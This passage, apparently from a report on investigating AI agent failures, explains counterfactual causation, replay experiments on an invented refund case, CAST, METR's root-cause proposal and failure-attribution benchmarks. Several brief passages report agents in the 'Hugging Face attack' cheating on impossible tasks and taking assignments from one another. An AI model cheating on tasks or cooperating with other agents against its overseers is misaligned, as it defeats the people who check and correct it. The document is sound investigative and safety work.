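A model of the rock-throwing needs five variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. Three equations connect them:

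- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1

Both children threw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. If Suzy had not thrown, SH would be 0, BH would become 1 and the bottle would still shatter. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, so the definition allows BH to stay frozen at 0. Removing Suzy's throw then leaves the bottle whole, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw changes nothing, whichever facts stay frozen, because Suzy's rock still hits.

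Freezing facts does not single out either the lightning or the match as the cause, because the fire still happens unless both are removed. Under the 2015 definition, the two together are the cause, and each is part of it.

Both patterns can occur in an AI system. Suppose the shop also had a nightly program that paid any claim the agent had left open. Stopping the agent's payment would not have saved the money, but that payment would still be the cause of the loss, and investigators would need the program's log to confirm that the program had not paid. If two faults are each enough to produce a failure, investigators would have to correct both at once, because if they correct one at a time, the failure will still occur and they may wrongly rule out both.

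The definition identifies causes only relative to a model, and someone has to choose the model's variables. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the fire started can make the lightning a cause in its own right. He considers this a strength, since a person who adds those variables presumably cares about the mechanism. He also says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one. A larger difficulty for investigators is that his equations give exactly one outcome for each set of inputs, while a language model may give different outcomes for the same inputs. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites a 2025 extension of the theory to models that include chance. Investigators can also estimate the probability of each outcome by experiment.

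### Why-Because Analysis

Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University developed Why-Because Analysis, which applies the counterfactual test to a whole accident. Investigators list the facts, decide which of them make up the accident, and identify its immediate causes. They then look for the causes of those causes, and continue backwards. The result is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, accompanied by a timeline.

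Sanders's *Why-Because Analysis* describes two checks on a causal graph. For each arrow, investigators ask whether the effect could have occurred without the cause. If not, the cause is necessary. They then ask whether all the causes of an effect, taken together, made it inevitable. If not, the graph is incomplete. Each check concerns only a small piece of the graph, so a group can divide up the analysis of a complicated accident.

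Sanders illustrates the method with a collision at Glenbrook, near Sydney, on 2 December 1999. An interurban train ran into the back of the Indian Pacific, a long-distance train that had been waiting at a signal. Ladkin (2005), in *Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident*, records that the Indian Pacific was just starting to move off. The graph has 14 boxes, which include a signal failure, a failed telephone link, the lack of a board showing where trains were, and a signaller who believed the line was clear and let the interurban train enter. The signaller's permission was necessary for the collision but not sufficient, because a driver proceeding with extreme caution could probably have stopped. The graph must therefore also include the driver's speed of up to 50 km/h and his belief that the line was clear.

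The checks can expose gaps in an official account. In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer applied a minimal version of them to the official report's statement of probable cause for the 1979 crash of a DC-10 airliner in Chicago. They found that the statement left out a factor that appeared in the body of the report, and that the omission affected public discussion of the accident.

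It is less certain that two groups would draw the same graph. Ladkin (2005), in *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, reports the claim that the method leads different groups to more or less the same causes, apart from differences in how they interpret the facts. That exception is large for AI incidents, where "the agent ignored the policy" and "the agent followed the policy it had" might describe the same log entry.

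In the refund case, arrows would lead to the payment from the customer's claim, the old order record and version 6 of the policy. A fourth arrow would lead to version 6 from the overnight mistake that restored it. Without running the agent again, the investigators can only judge whether each arrow is right. The sufficiency check is harder because they have to decide whether those three inputs guaranteed the payment, and a language model may usually pay given those inputs, but not always. They can measure how often it pays by rerunning the agent with the same inputs.

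### Replay as an experiment

Replay turns the counterfactual test into an experiment with these steps:

1. Restore the logged context up to a point just before the suspected cause.
2. Change one thing.
3. Let the agent continue from there many times.
4. Do the same without the change.
5. Compare how often the failure occurs.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes five kinds of change an investigator can make: have the model rerun the same decision, force a different action, replace what a tool returned, edit the earlier conversation, or swap in a different model. Giving the refund agent version 7 of the policy replaces a tool's result. *CausalFlow* (2026) draws on Halpern and Pearl's work to test the steps of a failed run by replacing them.

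Keeping the logged history fixed up to the change makes the result easier to interpret. A full rerun may diverge later for reasons unrelated to the change, so *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) compares only the agent's next decision. This takes less computation and better isolates the effect of the change, but this comparison alone doesn't show whether the agent would eventually have paid the refund.

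The change should be as narrow as possible. In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), researchers delete one of ten search results, replay the search from that step, and attribute whatever the agent then does differently to the missing document. This attribution is reasonable only if they can rule out chance, which takes repeated runs when the agent's output varies. The deletion also moves every later result up one place, so the agent sees a slightly different ranking too.

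The unchanged replays are a control. If an agent succeeds in 60% of the runs after a correction but would have succeeded in 50% without it, the correction raised the success rate by only 10 percentage points. Canale and Soulis (2026) call their control a placebo in *ReplayRCA*. They built a simulated retail back office where agents' tasks include choosing the current policy over an outdated one and deducting earlier refunds. Before changing an action, they re-execute all the earlier ones and check that every result matches the recording exactly. They then let the agent continue five times from the new action and five times from the original one, and subtract the second success rate from the first.

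### The refund case, replayed

The shop's investigators run the agent 50 times in each of four conditions. They use the model version and settings from the log, and a simulated payment service so that no money moves. Every run starts just before the agent reads the order record. The investigators change nothing in one condition and make one change in each of the others: they supply version 7 of the policy, supply an up-to-date order record, or tell the agent to keep its replies short.

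| Condition | Runs that paid | Rate | Reduction, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41 of 50 | 82% | | |
| Policy version 7 | 3 of 50 | 6% | 76 | 63 to 89 |
| Fresh order record | 2 of 50 | 4% | 78 | 66 to 90 |
| Shorter reply | 40 of 50 | 80% | 2 | −13 to 17 |

The payment was the normal result of the inputs the agent received, since it paid in 41 of the 50 unchanged runs. The interval for the policy effect comes from

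(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With p₁ = 0.82, p₂ = 0.06 and n = 50, this gives 0.76 ± 0.125, or about 63 to 89 percentage points. The formula is only approximate when one of the counts is as small as three. A method based on Wilson intervals, which suit small counts better, gives about 60 to 85, so the effect is large by either method.

The reply condition checks whether merely adding an instruction disturbs the agent. Since the agent sent its long reply only after the payment, a big drop would have meant that it does. The drop was 2 points, although 50 runs are too few to rule out a moderate disturbance.

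The investigators can use these rates to draw a conclusion about the one payment in question. Of 100 runs with the old policy, about 82 would end in a payment, compared with about 6 of 100 with version 7. Even if all 6 of those were among the 82, the other 76 payments would not have happened under version 7. So, taking the measured rates as exact, the probability that the old policy was necessary for this payment is at least 76/82, or about 93%. The same calculation for the old order record gives 95%.

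Two departures can each be necessary for a failure. The old record did not show the earlier refund, and the old policy let the agent pay a large sum without asking anyone. With a fresh record, the agent usually sees that the shop has already paid, and with version 7 of the policy, it usually stops to seek approval. Similarly, if a forest fire needs both lightning and a match, removing either one prevents the fire, and the simple but-for test correctly identifies both as causes.

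The two effects add up to 154 percentage points, so they can't be shares of the blame. Shah warns that testing one step at a time counts a joint failure twice in this way. The investigators can report that each departure was necessary, but they shouldn't say that the policy was responsible for 49% of the loss.

The result for version 7 shows only that the agent would probably not have paid on its own. A manager who received the approval request and looked at the same 26-hour-old record might have approved the payment.

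That leaves the missing approval. The investigators could make the gateway block every large payment that lacks approval. The block would stop the payment in all 50 runs because they had designed it to. This would confirm that the repair works but reveal little about why the agent didn't ask for approval. Canale and Soulis likewise say of their own scores that a change that makes a failed run succeed may or may not act on the earliest cause. Here the missing approval was mostly an effect of version 6, and the policy result already accounts for it.

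### When replay is impossible or misleading

Replay requires the same model, and providers retire models. Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out some obvious experiments, such as giving the model only solvable tasks to see how much of the cheating depended on impossible ones. The makers of the test estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for so few of the agents that results from it might not hold for the rest.

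Outside services change too. Investigators can play back the responses in the log, but only for requests that the agent made in the original run. Once they give the refund agent version 7, it asks for an approval it didn't request before, so the log contains no answer. They have to stop the run there or make up the manager's reply. A replay also must not send real payments or emails. Shah uses simulated tools in his demonstrations and treats real tools with side effects as out of scope.

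The log may be missing some inputs, such as a stored note about the customer that the agent consulted. The unchanged replays can help reveal this. If the agent had paid in only 1 of 50 unchanged replays, either the original payment was a rare outcome or an input was missing, and the investigators could not have determined which from the replays alone. The agent paid in 41 of the 50, which suggests that the log contains the inputs that mattered.

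Investigators can also spoil a replay by leaving traces of the original run in it. If they swap in version 7 but keep reasoning in which the agent already noted a €2,000 limit, the agent may keep using that limit. They need to restart the run from a point before the agent first saw the old policy. Replay is much harder when many agents are in contact, because changing one agent's action would have changed the others' replies, and only the original replies exist.

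A replay can show that an agent given version 6 and an old record will usually pay. But even a perfect replay can't show what in the agent's training led it to rely on an outdated record, because the model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

### How far back to go

The investigators could stop at the step where the agent ordered the payment. They could also go back to the system's design, which let the agent rely on a copy of the order database, or to the training, which hadn't taught the agent to treat the copy's age as a problem. They could go back further to the organisation, where nobody had noticed that an overnight process could restore a withdrawn policy. They can't use the counterfactual test to decide where to stop, because a change at any of these levels might have prevented the payment.

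Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that most methods stop too early. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete for complex, computer-intensive systems. She instead treats an accident as a failure of control, and explains the theory behind this approach in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. Her method for investigating accidents is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory).

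An investigator using CAST begins with the loss and the safety constraint that should have prevented it. In the refund case, the constraint is that the shop must not pay the same refund twice. The investigator then draws the control structure, meaning everyone and everything that was supposed to enforce the constraint, from the agent and gateway up to the staff who maintain the policy store and the managers who set the limits.

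For each of these, the investigator examines what it was supposed to control, what information it had, and why its actions made sense at the time. Leveson calls a controller's picture of the thing it controls its "process model", and accidents often happen when that picture is wrong. The agent's picture of the order was 26 hours out of date, and the staff wrongly believed version 7 was in force. The investigator also looks at communication between the levels and at gradual changes, and makes recommendations for the whole structure.

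CAST covers things that replay cannot, such as the shop's reasons for letting an agent pay refunds from a copied database. Its findings about the organisation are less certain, because the investigators cannot rerun the shop 50 times with different managers and must rely on interviews, documents and judgement.

### The dispute over root causes

Many organisations expect an investigation to name one root cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls this "root cause seduction". Naming a single cause gives people an illusion of control. They usually choose an operator's mistake or a technical fault and overlook management, so they fix a symptom, leave the process that produced it in place, and have the same accident again.

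The refund case supports the objection. If the shop called the old policy the root cause, it would restore version 7 and close the case. But version 7 lets the agent pay up to €200 without approval, so the agent could keep paying small refunds twice whenever its order record was out of date. If the shop blamed the order record instead, a future mistake in the policy store could still let the agent make large payments without approval.

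A causal test is also not enough to choose between necessary causes. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. Better supervision might have prevented the crash too, so the ranking is a judgement about which failure mattered more.

People who want a definite cause can reasonably reply that an organisation can only repair something specific. For Shah, which step caused a failure is "the question that determines what to fix". A report that lists the data, the design, the training and the culture as causes may leave nobody with a task to finish. Broad findings are also harder to check. The shop can replace its copied records with a live lookup, replay the case and see whether the duplicate payments stop, but it has no such test for "improve oversight".

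The reply shows that each repair needs a target, but not that an incident has only one. The shop can list both tested causes, assign a repair to each, and add the organisational weaknesses, noting that the evidence for them is of a different kind. It can also reduce the damage from causes it has not found. Entropic Thoughts, a software practitioner's blog, argues that no one can eliminate accidents from complex systems, so designers should also limit the effects of accidents. The shop might, for example, cap what the agent can pay out in a day.

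### Tracing behaviour back to training

When an agent does something nobody asked for, investigators may have to look for the cause in its training. They first need to establish what kind of behaviour they are explaining. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action is not enough to show that a model has bad aims. In most published cases where researchers looked further into worrying behaviour, they found a benign explanation.

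METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July 2026. The summary in METR's *Updates* lists three parts: the questions that outside investigators should answer, the access they might need, and how they should share their findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

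Some of the questions are about the behaviour itself, such as when it appeared and whether the agent would have done something worse under other conditions. The rest are about its origin. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for what it does. They would also ask whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether the developer's planned fix would address its cause.

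METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack the day after it published the proposal. The table compares the access METR had called for with the access the investigators of that attack received.

| Access in METR's proposal | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
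| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Using classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents | Origins in training were out of scope |
| Ablations, which remove part of the training data to see what changes | Origins in training were out of scope |

A search of the training data could show that the model had often been rewarded for behaviour like that in the incident, which would make training a plausible cause. An ablation applies the counterfactual test to training by retraining a model without the suspect data and checking whether the behaviour still appears. For the largest models, investigators might have to repeat only a late stage of training or use a smaller model, and the result might not carry over.

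This kind of access could have settled one question from the Hugging Face investigation. Agents on the message board took on assignments from one another, and an OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training might explain why they cooperated so readily, but the investigators could not find out within the agreed scope. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

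## Locating the decisive step automatically

Replay can show whether a suspected step caused a failure, but someone has to choose which steps to test. Some transcripts have more than a hundred steps, and rerunning the agent 50 times for every step would be slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search, a task they call failure attribution. A program receives the transcript of a failed run and has to identify the decisive step and the agent responsible for it.

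*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would make the run succeed. The systems in this research usually have several agents with different jobs, and the responsible agent is the one that took the decisive step.

In one of their examples, a system has to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieves a table with the right data. At step 16, an assistant agent misreads it, leaving out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and including *Wonder Woman 1984*, which was just outside the top ten. At step 19, the system answers five films instead of six. Step 16 is the decisive step because reading the table correctly there would have led to the right answer.

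### The Who&When benchmark

Many of these studies test their methods on Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human annotations of the responsible agent and the decisive step. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled the team of agents. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. According to Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, the CaptainAgent runs have at most 10 steps, while the Magentic-One runs average 52 and reach 130. "Short runs" and "long runs" below refer to these two groups.

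Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and exact-step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right step. Identifying the agent is easier because a run has only about four to six agents on average, and one agent may take many steps.

The benchmark came with three ways of prompting a language model:

- All-at-Once gives the model the whole transcript and asks for the agent and the step.
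- Step-by-Step shows the model one more step at a time and asks whether the decisive error has occurred.
- Binary Search asks which half of the transcript contains the error, then divides that half, and continues until one step is left.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reran all three with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Their results give an idea of where the field started.

| Strategy | Agent, short runs | Exact step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Exact step, long runs |
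|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 53.4% | 14.8% | 59.8% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-Step | 30.2% | 20.6% | 49.4% | 13.8% |
| Binary Search | 58.7% | 22.2% | 12.6% | 4.6% |

All-at-Once named the right agent in about 60% of the long runs but the right step in only 7%. Choosing the longest step would have been right in about 20% of the long runs, which is better than any of the three strategies did. Binary Search can't recover from a wrong choice, which is a weakness in long transcripts because they require more choices. A transcript of 52 steps takes about six choices, and if each is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time.

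### Checking rules and comparing runs

Checking the transcript against rules can improve on a plain prompt. AgentRx does this and passes the violations to a language model, which chooses the decisive step. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, FlowFixer, for workflows that users build by connecting ready-made components, or nodes.

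A language model writes rules for each node, requiring that the necessary inputs and outputs exist, that the nodes ran in a sensible order, and that their contents fit together. For a travel planner, the rules might require an itinerary that isn't empty, comes after the search for travel information and stays within the user's budget. A program checks the rules and gives each node a suspicion score. The score is higher for nodes that broke a larger share of their rules and for nodes near the start, because an early error can affect more of what follows.

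Like a written policy, the generated rules miss whatever their writer didn't think of. The model that writes them also sees each node's outputs, so it may write rules that a flawed output happens to satisfy.

FAMAS runs the same task repeatedly and looks for actions that are more common when the task fails. It adapts spectrum analysis from software testing, in which programmers suspect the lines of code that run often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones. A common formula for this, known as Ochiai, is

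suspicion = f / √[F × (f + s)]

where F is the number of failed runs, and f and s are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain the action. If an action occurs in 9 of 10 failed runs and 3 of 40 successful ones, its score is 9/√(10 × 12), or 0.82. An action that occurs in all 50 runs scores only 0.45.

An agent's apology after an error could score as high as the error, because the two occur together. As in any comparison with successful runs, routine mistakes look normal and the reference runs become outdated. OAT, a related method that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use for comparison, learns from successful runs to predict how a run should continue and flags the step that differs most from its prediction.

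### Tracing how steps depend on each other

After an agent makes a mistake, its later steps may be reasonable responses to the resulting bad information. A method that evaluates each step separately can misidentify one of those later steps as the cause of the failure. FALAT and DeFA are designed to avoid this by tracing what each step used from earlier ones.

FALAT has four stages:

1. A language model writes an expectation of how the task should go. For this it sees the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between. It then summarises the transcript at several levels of detail and selects suspicious steps.
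2. It labels the links between them, for example where one step builds on another, introduces a new error or corrects an old one.
3. It keeps up to three candidates, judges whether correcting each would have produced the right answer, and chooses the earliest that qualifies.
4. It compares that step with its neighbours, up to two steps away on either side, and switches if one of them fits better.

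The model writes the expectation without seeing the intermediate steps, so the failed run's reasoning can't shape the baseline. When Rafi and colleagues removed the expectation, exact-step accuracy with GPT-5.4-Mini fell from 42.0% to 36.5% on short runs but barely changed on long runs, going from 22.2% to 22.4%. Predicting how a long task should go may be harder for the model, although 58 runs are too few to be sure.

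DeFA maps the links between steps across the whole transcript before it looks for errors. It divides a long transcript into segments and reads each one in full alongside summaries of the others. It then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects, and a language model uses this map to choose the decisive step. When Deng and colleagues removed the links from the evidence at the final stage but kept the same candidate steps, exact-step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. This is good evidence that the links help the model distinguish causes from consequences.

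Both methods apply a form of the counterfactual test, but they rely on a language model's judgement of what would have happened instead of correcting the step and rerunning the system.

### Learning from labelled failures and rerunning

AgenTracer is a model trained on failures labelled with their decisive step. The labels came from replaying runs with corrections and from planting faults. This is cheaper than having people label thousands of transcripts, but the model may be worse at recognising kinds of error missing from its training examples.

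DoVer proposes an explanation of the failure, then tests it by changing the run accordingly and checking whether the result improves. This is a form of replay, like the policy test in the invented refund case, and it has the same practical limits.

Each method compares the failed run with a different baseline:

| Method | Baseline |
|---|---|
| AgentRx and FlowFixer | Rules that a run should satisfy |
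| FAMAS | Other runs of the same task, including successful ones |
| FALAT | A language model's expectation of how the task should go |
| DeFA | The task's requirements and the information in earlier steps |
| AgenTracer | The labelled failures in its training data |
| DoVer | The same run with something changed |

A method misses whatever its baseline misses. When several methods identify the same step, their agreement is stronger evidence if they use different baselines and language models.

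### Results in 2026

Deng and colleagues report that DeFA, using the model GLM-5.2, identified the right agent in 72.3% of all 184 Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7%. With the same model, AgentRx reached 59.8% and 38.6%. Other studies report results for short and long runs separately. The table includes Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, and three commercial models that received only a prompt. The results for the commercial models come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

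| Method | Model | Agent, short runs | Exact step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Exact step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 68.0% | 46.0% | 66.3% | 25.9% |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.7% | 38.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| AgenTracer | AgenTracer-8B | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3% | 47.6% | 67.8% | 34.5% |
| Prompt only | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
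| Prompt only | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Prompt only | Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

GPT-5.6 Terra does surprisingly well with only a prompt. Its exact-step accuracy, weighted by the benchmark's mix of short and long runs, is about 47%, compared with 52.7% for DeFA and about 40% for FALAT with MiniMax 2.5. Rafi and colleagues' argument that stronger models alone are not enough for reliable results still seems right, but a newer model with a simple prompt could erase much of a specialised method's apparent advantage.

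The ranking is uncertain because the studies used different models and different subsets of the runs. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested 63 short runs and only 28 long ones. Opus 4.8 therefore got just one more long run right than Opus 5, whose score of 35.7% has a 95% interval of about 21% to 54%. DeFA, FALAT and SOAP also each ranked first in tests run by their own developers.

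The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of method. Who&When Pro, a newer and much larger collection than Who&When, contains runs in which researchers planted the error. Deng and colleagues tested 300 of its text transcripts with GLM-5.2, and DeFA identified the exact step in 80.3% of them. But All-at-Once reached 69.7% with the same model, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. Many of the Pro runs are short, some have more than one accepted answer, and a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. An accuracy of 80% on Pro is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool would do on a deployer's transcripts.

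Accuracy falls sharply as transcripts get longer. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step 17.2% of the time, or in about 5 of 29 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be roughly 8% to 35%. Methods often come close without being exact. On long runs, FALAT's answer was within five steps of the annotated one 43% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. In those cases, an investigator could find the annotated step by reading the steps around the answer, but in the other half or so, they would have no warning that the answer was far off.

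### Attribution without step labels

A company can often tell automatically that a run failed, but labelling the decisive step takes an expert. SOAP, from October 2026, tries to learn from failed runs that nobody has labelled. An openly available language model reads each transcript and turns each step into a long list of numbers. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so the main patterns in these numbers reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP scores a step higher the worse it fits a selected group of those patterns.

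It then adjusts the scores, because the consequences of a mistake can look stranger than the mistake. While the model reads a later step, its attention weights indicate how much it draws on each earlier one. SOAP uses them to pass suspicion backwards:

new score of step i = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the step's original score, Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps that draw on it, weighted by how much each one does, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose an early step scores 4 and the final step, which draws on it, scores 5. With γ at 0.6, the early step's new score is 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The final step stays at 5 because no steps follow it, so SOAP now chooses the early step. This adjustment raised exact-step accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on short runs, but by only about one percentage point on long runs.

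SOAP still needs some labels to choose its settings, though not for training. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled steps in 20% of the runs for this. SOAP also works best when its reference runs come from the same system as the failed run. A separate model can read the transcript, so a deployer can use the method even when the failed agent's provider keeps its model private.

SOAP also ranks every step, which makes it possible to test how good a shortlist would be. The last column gives the estimated chance that five steps chosen at random would include the decisive one.

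| Runs | In SOAP's top step | In its top three | In its top five | In five random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 47.6% | 74.6% | 91.0% | About 60% |
| Long | 34.5% | 42.5% | 50.6% | About 25% |

A five-step shortlist covers more than half of a typical short run, so the 91% is less impressive than it looks. The shortlist is more useful on long runs, where it narrows about 50 steps to five, but there it misses the decisive step half the time.

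### What models encode but do not answer

Zheng and colleagues asked whether language models do badly at failure attribution because they lack the relevant information or because they fail to use it in their answers. For each of seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and scores each step. If a probe can identify the decisive step, the activations must contain information about it.

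On short runs, the best of three prompting strategies identified the exact step 11% to 24% of the time, depending on the model, while the probes did so 37% to 48% of the time. On long runs, the ranges were 4% to 18% for prompting and 18% to 29% for the probes. The researchers then altered the models while they were running, linking the parts that tended to attend to the decisive step with the parts that most influenced the answer. With this change, every model identified the exact step more often than with the best prompt on both short and long runs, but usually less often than the probe did.

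The results suggest that these models contain useful information that they fail to express. But the probes were trained on labelled examples that the prompted models had not seen, so some of the gap may come from that training. A probe could, for example, learn where in a transcript annotators tend to place the error. The experiment is also weak evidence about the strongest models, because outsiders can't read their activations to probe them. The commercial models in the study, given only a prompt, did about as well as the small models' probes.

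Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use another internal signal. They compare how likely a step is under a model that has undergone reinforcement learning with how likely it is under the version from before that training:

score = log [P(step after training) / P(step before training)]

A low score means training made the step less likely, which may indicate a mistake. The researchers report that this locates errors almost as accurately as a method trained to find them. But most providers don't release both versions of a model, so a deployer could seldom use it. The scores could also be misleading when the training is at fault. If reinforcement learning had taught an agent to cheat, the cheating steps could receive high scores.

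### Failures without a single decisive step

The benchmarks score methods on naming a single step, but some failures could have been prevented by correcting any one of several steps. In the invented refund case, replay showed that either a fresh order record or version 7 of the policy would usually have prevented the payment. The agent read the record 30 seconds before the policy, so under the usual definition, reading the record would be the decisive step merely because it came first.

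If two steps both qualified, FALAT would select the earlier one. DeFA uses how directly each step explains the failure, so it might select the later one. The two methods could therefore disagree even if both were working as designed.

The agent also probably made no error at either step, since it asked for information and received an outdated version. The mistake that restored version 6 happened overnight, before the run began, so it isn't a step in the transcript and a method that has to choose a step can't select it.

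If two errors are each enough to cause a failure, no single step is decisive. Rafi and colleagues allow for this by formally defining the cause as the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right result. Their experiments use the single-step version to match the benchmark, and they acknowledge that the method may be less precise when a failure has several interacting causes. A newer method, EDGE, looks for several kinds of error in one transcript, which is more realistic for cases like the refund.

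### Whether the labels are right

Accuracy scores on a benchmark are only as reliable as its annotations. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues warn that step labels are often ambiguous and can require considerable expertise. If two careful annotators would choose the same step in only 80% of runs, a tool that always agreed with one of them would score 80% against the other.

Researchers can partly address doubt about which step was decisive by accepting more than one step, as Who&When Pro sometimes does, or by counting near misses. Planting an error removes most of the doubt about its location, but the resulting failures may not resemble natural ones. A deployer could instead have two people independently label a sample of its own failed runs, then compare the tool's agreement with them to their agreement with each other.

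### Knowing that the run failed

Every run in these benchmarks is known to have failed. For a deployed agent, whether a run failed may be the hardest thing to establish. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent can fail without an error message, and that several different responses to the same request may all be acceptable.

A method that always picks the highest-scoring step will also pick one in a successful run. If a customer complains about a refund that was correct, the tool will still flag a step as the cause. Investigators can test for this by mixing in successful transcripts, as they would with human reviewers. If the tool's explanations for the successful transcripts are just as convincing, its explanation for the failed run is weak evidence.

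### Transcripts with parts missing

Who&When provides the complete conversation between the agents, in order and with each speaker's name. A deployer's records are often less complete, so they might not include the decisive step.

Zheng and colleagues say that fuller records can substantially improve attribution, citing TraceElephant, a benchmark that also includes the information each agent had when it acted. This suggests that scores on complete transcripts overstate how well a tool can work with a deployer's partial logs. Ma and colleagues likewise describe workflow failures as only partly observable from the execution record.

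Long transcripts are a further problem. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues gave SOAP's language model at most 8,192 tokens at a time and dropped the oldest steps when a transcript exceeded that limit. Many transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens, so SOAP would have discarded almost everything before the step it was scoring, which could easily include the decisive error.

### A list of suspects to test

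An investigator can use these tools to decide which steps to test first, but should not report a tool's answer as the cause. Even DeFA, at 52.7% accuracy, named the wrong step in nearly half of the benchmark runs, and real incidents are likely to be harder.

A shortlist can still save a lot of work. Replaying every step of a 52-step transcript 50 times, plus 50 unchanged runs for comparison, would take 2,650 runs. Testing only five suspected steps the same way would take 300. SOAP's top five missed the decisive step in about half of the long runs, so investigators should also test the departures they found themselves, including those that happened before the transcript begins.

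The tools can be useful for repairs even when they are sometimes wrong. Deng and colleagues added DeFA to a system that rewrites an agent's instructions after analysing its past runs. Accuracy on 100 spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own failure analysis. An engineer who wants fewer failures overall can tolerate some wrong diagnoses if the changes pass later tests. But an investigator has to explain one particular failure, and an average improvement over 100 tasks doesn't show that its diagnosis is right.

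Investigators should also read the transcript around each suspected step before replaying it. Most of these methods rely on a language model to interpret the transcript, and in the Hugging Face investigation GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing. If replay confirms a suspected step, the report can present the replay as the evidence and mention the tool only to explain why investigators tested that step.
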